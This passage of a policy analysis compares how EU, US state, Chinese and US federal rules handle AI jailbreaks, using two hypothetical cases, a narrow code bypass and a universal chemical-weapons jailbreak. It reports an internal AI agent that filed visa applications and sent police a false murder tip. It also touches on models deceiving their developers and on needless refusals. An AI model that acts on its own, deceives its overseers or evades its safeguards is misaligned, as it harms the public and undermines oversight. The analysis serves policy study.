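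Publication is riskier than private sharing because it cannot be reversed. For this reason, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers publish only a general account of their work. If a technique still works on downloaded models, even that account would have to be vague. Statistics on severity and repair times could still be published, since they would give an attacker little help.

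## What the law requires when safeguards fail

The severity scales and reporting programmes that companies have set up so far are voluntary, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models. Two hypothetical cases show how much these laws require when somebody gets past a model's safeguards.

In the first case, a user finds a narrow bypass that gets a leading model to point out a flaw in some old code when it should have refused. Nobody is harmed. In the second, researchers find a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to most questions about making chemical weapons. They tell the developer the same day, before anyone has misused the jailbreak. In both hypothetical cases, the developer is large enough, and its model took enough computing to train, for all the laws to apply.

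In the table, a framework is the safety plan that a developer writes for itself.

| Does the developer have to | EU Code of Practice | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model resist jailbreaks? | Yes, but to no set level | Only as far as its own framework promises | As in California | As in California, from 2028 |
| Let outsiders test it? | Yes, with exceptions | No set amount, but it must disclose their role | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
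| Report the narrow bypass? | No | No | No | No |
| Report the universal jailbreak? | Probably, by updating a report to the regulator | No | No | No |
| Fix it by a deadline? | No date, but it must act if the risk is unacceptable | No | No | No |
| Pay a penalty? | Possibly, for breaking the AI Act | Up to $1 million, for breaking its own framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, on the same ground | As in New York, from 2028 |

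### Which models the laws cover, and when

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's power to enforce the Act for these models, for example by demanding information or recalling a model, was set to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which the Commission's AI Office published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

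The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that deals with jailbreaks. It covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it.

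The state laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times higher, and most of their duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with computing below the lowest threshold falls outside all three laws, however capable it is.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, followed the governor's veto of a stronger bill. A California State Assembly analysis called it "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It also takes effect in January 2027, but developers have another year before they need a framework and an audit.

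When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, only one of the three state laws, California's, was in force, and the European Commission could not yet enforce the EU rules.

### What counts as a reportable incident

All three states require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define it in the same way. The definition appears in California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers four kinds of event:

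1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
2. there is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
3. the developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury";
4. a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to make it do so, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

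Neither case fits any of the four kinds of event. The first three require that someone has already been harmed. The fourth does not, but it concerns a model that deceives its developer, whereas in a jailbreak a user tricks the model. A developer that learns of a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons therefore does not have to report it to any of the three states. The states also require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only when the event is already a critical safety incident.

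Some jailbreaks that do cause harm would not count either. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so Claude's part in it would probably not have qualified, however much damage it did.

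The definition is stricter than the industry's own approach in one respect. It excludes risks from information that people can already get in a similar form, but only if they can get it "from a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic's severity scale, by contrast, counts other companies' models as existing tools. Under the state laws, a developer could not use this exclusion for dangerous chemistry information just because a competitor's model gives the same answer. This partly prevents every company from reporting almost no uplift by comparing its model with everyone else's.

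An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act defined an incident more broadly. It gave developers 72 hours to report any event suggesting that a model "could cause or has caused critical harm", according to the legal information site Mondaq. The universal jailbreak would probably have counted. The amended law uses California's narrower definition. The final act also leaves out third-party audits and has lower fines than the original proposal, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

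Companies benefit from the similarity between the states' laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have effectively set a national compliance standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI supports this approach and calls it "reverse federalism". But a national standard built this way has the same gap in every state, including any that later copies the definition.

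### Near misses in Europe

Companies that sign the EU code also report serious incidents only after harm, but they have to report less severe ones. The deadline depends on what the model's involvement led to:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights.

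A single death is enough to require a report, and the company must also report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved. The 2025 espionage campaign would probably qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach, even though people supervised it. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, so companies have some room to decide what counts.

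The code also defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". It sets no separate deadline for reporting one. A near miss matters mainly because it may force a company to revise its Model Report, the document in which it explains to the AI Office why its model's risks are acceptable.

It is debatable whether the universal jailbreak is a near miss, because the researchers who found it did not intend to hurt anyone and so arguably no incident was about to happen. But the company must also revise the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its explanation has been "materially undermined". If it had told the AI Office that its safeguards would keep people from getting help with chemical weapons, a universal jailbreak undermines that explanation. The code would then require the company to reassess the model's risks,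 revise the report within a "reasonable amount of time", and send it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally.

A more cautious company might not have to revise anything if it had written that it expected experts to find a universal jailbreak eventually and that it relied on monitoring to catch anyone who used one. The researchers' discovery would then be roughly what it had predicted. This is sensible if the monitoring works, but two companies whose models are vulnerable to the same jailbreak may have different obligations to the AI Office.

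The narrow bypass would probably not change what the company has to do, because its explanation of why the model is acceptably safe should not depend on blocking every request about old code. The company still has to give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, and might mention the bypass there.

### How much resistance is enough

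Signatories to the EU code promise safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the code lists jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples. The code does not define "sufficiently" by a success rate, a number of hours or a cost. Instead, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, adds a safety margin that allows for people circumventing its safeguards, and justifies both to the AI Office. The company may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable by those criteria.

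The code limits this freedom a little. A company has to test its safeguards against attack using methods that are at least "state of the art", and a recital adds that appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art too. A regulator could use this to compare companies. If two developers' safeguards stop every attack in FAR.AI's test and a third developer's can be broken for $58, the third will have trouble arguing that it uses the best available methods. The AI Office would still have to decide how far behind the leaders a company may fall. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide.

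The states leave even more to the developer, which must describe in its framework how it assesses catastrophic risks and applies mitigations, and must then follow that framework. A developer that promises its model will withstand 40 hours of expert attack violates the law if it releases one that its own testers broke in ten hours, but a violation would be very hard to prove if it had promised only "appropriate safeguards". Precise promises therefore carry a greater risk of penalties, which gives developers a reason to avoid them. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

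The law may have more effect through its ban on materially false or misleading statements by developers about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. If the company in the second case kept advertising that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, it could face a penalty unless it could show that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This gives researchers some leverage, since a company that has received a detailed report can hardly claim ignorance. But the company can comply by deleting the claim without fixing the jailbreak.

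### What outside testers may see

Signatories to the European code of practice must have qualified independent evaluators test a model as part of its full risk assessment. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if they search early and cannot find a suitable evaluator. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and the one with the fewest safeguards. Comparing the two shows how much the safeguards contribute. Companies promise not to retaliate against these evaluators and, except in unusual cases, may delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. That is much better for researchers than the open-ended confidentiality agreements in some bug bounties. However, companies choose the evaluators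 by criteria they publish themselves, so the researchers in the second case would have these protections only if the company had already accepted them as evaluators. A working method for getting chemical weapons advice from a model might also count as an unusual case, which would allow a longer delay.

In the three states, the framework must cover the use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must also publish the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The laws set no minimum for that involvement, so a developer that expected little public criticism could presumably report very little outside testing and still comply.

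From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit by a third party with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, including following its own framework. If the framework promises a week of test attacks before each release, the auditor can confirm that the week took place but does not have to judge whether it was long enough or try to break the model.

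### Fixes and fines

No regime in the table gives a developer a fixed number of days to stop a jailbreak. The EU code comes closest, because it requires a company to strengthen its safeguards and reassess the risk when a model's risk is no longer acceptable, and to restrict, withdraw or recall the model if necessary. In the second case, the company would probably have to act quickly if it concluded that its safeguards had failed. The company makes that judgement first, and the AI Office can then disagree.

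A strict deadline for fixing jailbreaks would be hard to write. Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique within about two weeks, but blocking one prompt may leave many variants that work. A law could instead give the developer a few days to confirm a reported jailbreak and decide on interim measures, such as closer monitoring or tighter access, without setting a date for the full fix. None of the four texts has such a rule.

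The state laws allow a penalty only if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident, skips the audit Illinois requires, or breaks its own framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York and Illinois. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

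European fines can be far larger. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act allowed the Commission to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, 3% would be $600 million. But a fine of that size would require a clear violation, and the company would argue in court about what "sufficiently robust" means.

### China's refusal threshold

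China has set numerical thresholds for refusals. In February 2024 a national standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which it has since developed into a national standard. Under the 2024 document, a provider builds a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a random sample. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample from a second bank of questions it should answer, so it cannot pass by refusing everything.

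These percentages are easy to check, but a regulator can learn little about jailbreaks from them unless the provider puts disguised requests in the question bank. In Struppek and colleagues' stress test, which was separate from FAR.AI's leaderboard, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request sent unchanged but answered nearly all of them after a simple attack. A refusal threshold of this kind would not have revealed the universal jailbreak in the second case.

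### Federal orders, promises and export controls

The US federal government has relied mostly on cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, set up a voluntary process for working with developers. According to Anthropic, Section 2(d) also created a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and the company has promised to take part. The clearinghouse would be a natural place to report software flaws found by a jailbroken model, but it is less clearly the place to report a jailbreak itself, especially one about chemistry. The White House accord of 29 September with AI companies is also voluntary, so it does not legally require a developer to report or fix either of the two jailbreaks.

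Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal AI agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports that the White House then ordered frontier companies in October to disclose any known "rogue AI" incidents immediately and help repair the damage. He considers this the closest the administration had come to a mandate. But the order concerns agents that misbehave on their own, so it does not obviously cover cases where a user tricks a model.

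That leaves export controls, which the Commerce Department used in June to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. They are a poor substitute for a safety law because they regulate who may receive a technology, not how well a developer must protect it. A company that can check nationality could comply with a similar order and still leave a jailbroken model available to Americans. Export controls are also unpredictable, since officials used them over a bypass much like the one in the first case, but nothing would require them to act in the second.

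California and New York may accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule in place of those their own laws require. Illinois has a similar arrangement but also requires equivalent audits. A federal rule could qualify without being broader than the states' rules, so it too could leave harmless jailbreaks unreported.

### Missing rules and vague ones

Some of these problems arise because rules are missing. The first missing rule is a duty to report a serious jailbreak before it causes harm. Without one, a regulator in the three states might learn of the second case only from the newspapers. Large developers there must regularly send the state summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, but these cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, not from customers' use.

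The technique in the second case might work on several companies' models, but neither the state laws nor the EU code requires the developer to warn the others. Even if the event were reportable, the states would keep the report confidential and publish only anonymous totals. New York's first yearly report of these totals is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

Third, no rule requires developers to give outsiders a working way to report a jailbreak. The state laws require a developer to publish a way to contact it when it releases a model, but an email address that only sends automatic replies would probably be enough. The EU code lists bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels only as examples of what a company might do. The states also let members of the public report critical safety incidents directly, but a researcher's jailbreak doesn't qualify as one.

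Protection for people who report is also uneven. In California and Illinois, an employee responsible for assessing such risks can tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public, and the developer may not retaliate. This might protect an employee who knew of the universal jailbreak and saw the company ignore it, but not the researchers who found it, because they do not work there. The final New York act has no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState.

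Other rules set no measurable standard. Europe requires sufficient robustness, acceptable risk and report updates within a reasonable time. The states require developers to follow frameworks whose content the developers largely choose. Adding more duties of this kind would not help much, because a regulator still could not tell from the text whether a given model complies. A measurable standard would have to specify what kind of attacker a model must withstand, for how long, and how many requests it may wrongly refuse.

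Not every missing rule should be given a number, though. Requiring a report of any bypass would give regulators more cases like the first one than they could handle. A reporting rule could use one of the draft severity scales to set a cut-off, but someone other than the developer would then need to assign the rating.

### Minimum standards

One response is to require a minimum level of resistance to attack. After the June shutdown, Anthropic called for common rules to be "codified in strong regulation" and applied equally to all frontier developers. Anthropic would benefit from this, since its own safeguards are among the strongest and its competitors would have to spend more. But equal rules would also close an attacker's easiest route, which is to switch from a well-defended model to a poorly defended one. The Minimal Standard that Timm and colleagues propose is an example of what such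 a rule could contain.

The main difficulty with a fixed test is that developers would train their models to pass it. A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative once every company knows it, and attackers would start with whatever the set leaves out. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, so it would have counted as adequate under a law based on that fixed test. But UK AISI's experts, who adapted their attacks, had broken a version of it before launch.

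Regulators could reduce this problem by changing the attacks regularly and adding a few days of expert testing for the most capable models, but they would need staff who can do the work. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and cited the UK institute's higher pay and faster hiring as an example. Without such staff, regulators could still use a minimum standard to catch the weakest safeguards, which is worth doing, but they would miss many jailbreaks like the one in the second case.

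### Strict liability

Others would let companies decide how well their models resist jailbreaks, but make them pay for the harm when safeguards fail. Under strict liability, someone who causes harm is responsible even if they were not careless and meant no harm. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must compensate anyone the tiger hurts, whatever precautions the owner took. Strict liability would suit jailbreaks in one respect, because courts would not have to decide how much resistance is reasonable. A negligence case would depend on that question, and there is no agreed standard for answering it.

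Strict liability could also encourage companies to spend the right amount on safeguards. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $25 million of expected damage a year, so a company that would have to pay for the whole disaster should buy it. But a company with only $1 billion would go bankrupt and could lose no more than that. The safeguard would save it an expected $5 million a year, which is less than the safeguard costs. Strict liability therefore works worst for the largest disasters, unless the law also requires companies to carry enough insurance.

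A victim would still have to show that the model caused the harm, which may be a harder problem. An attacker may have used several models, a library and a human teacher, as Boko Haram's members did. The attacker's own crime also comes between the model's answer and the injury. New York's act expressly lets a developer argue that somebody else is responsible. Kahn adds that strict liability might not work, could discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. Strict liability would do nothing directly in either of the invented cases, since nobody has been hurt, although the threat of a lawsuit might make the second developer fix the jailbreak sooner.

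### Voluntary standards

Supporters of voluntary standards can point out that jailbreaks change faster than statutes. New York took nine months from passing its first bill to signing the final amendment, and a company might release several models in that time. A group of companies can change a severity scale or a test in a week. Voluntary agreements can also include companies with poor records. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed FAR.AI's test, but Google belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have agreed to share information about jailbreaks.

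But a company can sign an agreement and do little to honour it. Meta is also a member of the forum, yet its vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks. If good safeguards cost money and annoy customers, a company that skimps on them gains an advantage over those that keep their word.

American companies are also not entirely free to refuse. Kahn describes the administration's approach as nominally voluntary, with a strong implication that companies that did not comply would face restrictions on releasing their products. Developers may cooperate because of that threat, but they are left uncertain about what they must do to avoid restrictions. Under a vague statute, a company could at least challenge the regulator's interpretation in court.

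### Defenders and open-weight models

The last position is scepticism about regulating safeguards at all. In cybersecurity, strict safeguards mostly inconvenience defenders, while attackers can download a model without them. The June bypass supports this, since Anthropic's fix blocked more harmless requests and an open-weight model could find the same flaws. If a law penalised jailbreaks but not needless refusals, a sensible company would block even more harmless requests. Kahn reports that Sam Altman has warned of a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from increasingly powerful open models. Better filters on ChatGPT would not prevent those problems.

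The EU code addresses open weights before release. It lists fine-tuning attacks as well as jailbreaks, and companies following it must consider how they distribute a model. Since a little fine-tuning can undo most safety training, a company might be unable to publish a dangerous model's weights and still comply with the code. It could filter dangerous material out of the training data, or offer the model only through its own service at first. Once the weights are published, however, the Commission cannot recall copies from people's computers. The largest gap is for models from developers who neither sign the code nor fear European fines.

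This argument is strongest for software flaws that open-weight models can already find. It is weaker for the newest abilities, because defenders have some months to repair software before open-weight models catch up. It is weaker still for biology and chemistry, where most users don't need the blocked information and poisons can't be patched as software can. A law that treats the two cases at the start of this section alike would therefore be wrong in one of them. Regulators could require models to strongly resist prompt attacks that seek help with mass-casualty weapons. In cybersecurity, they could limit this requirement to abilities that other available models lack, but they would have to review which abilities those are every few months as open-weight models improve.
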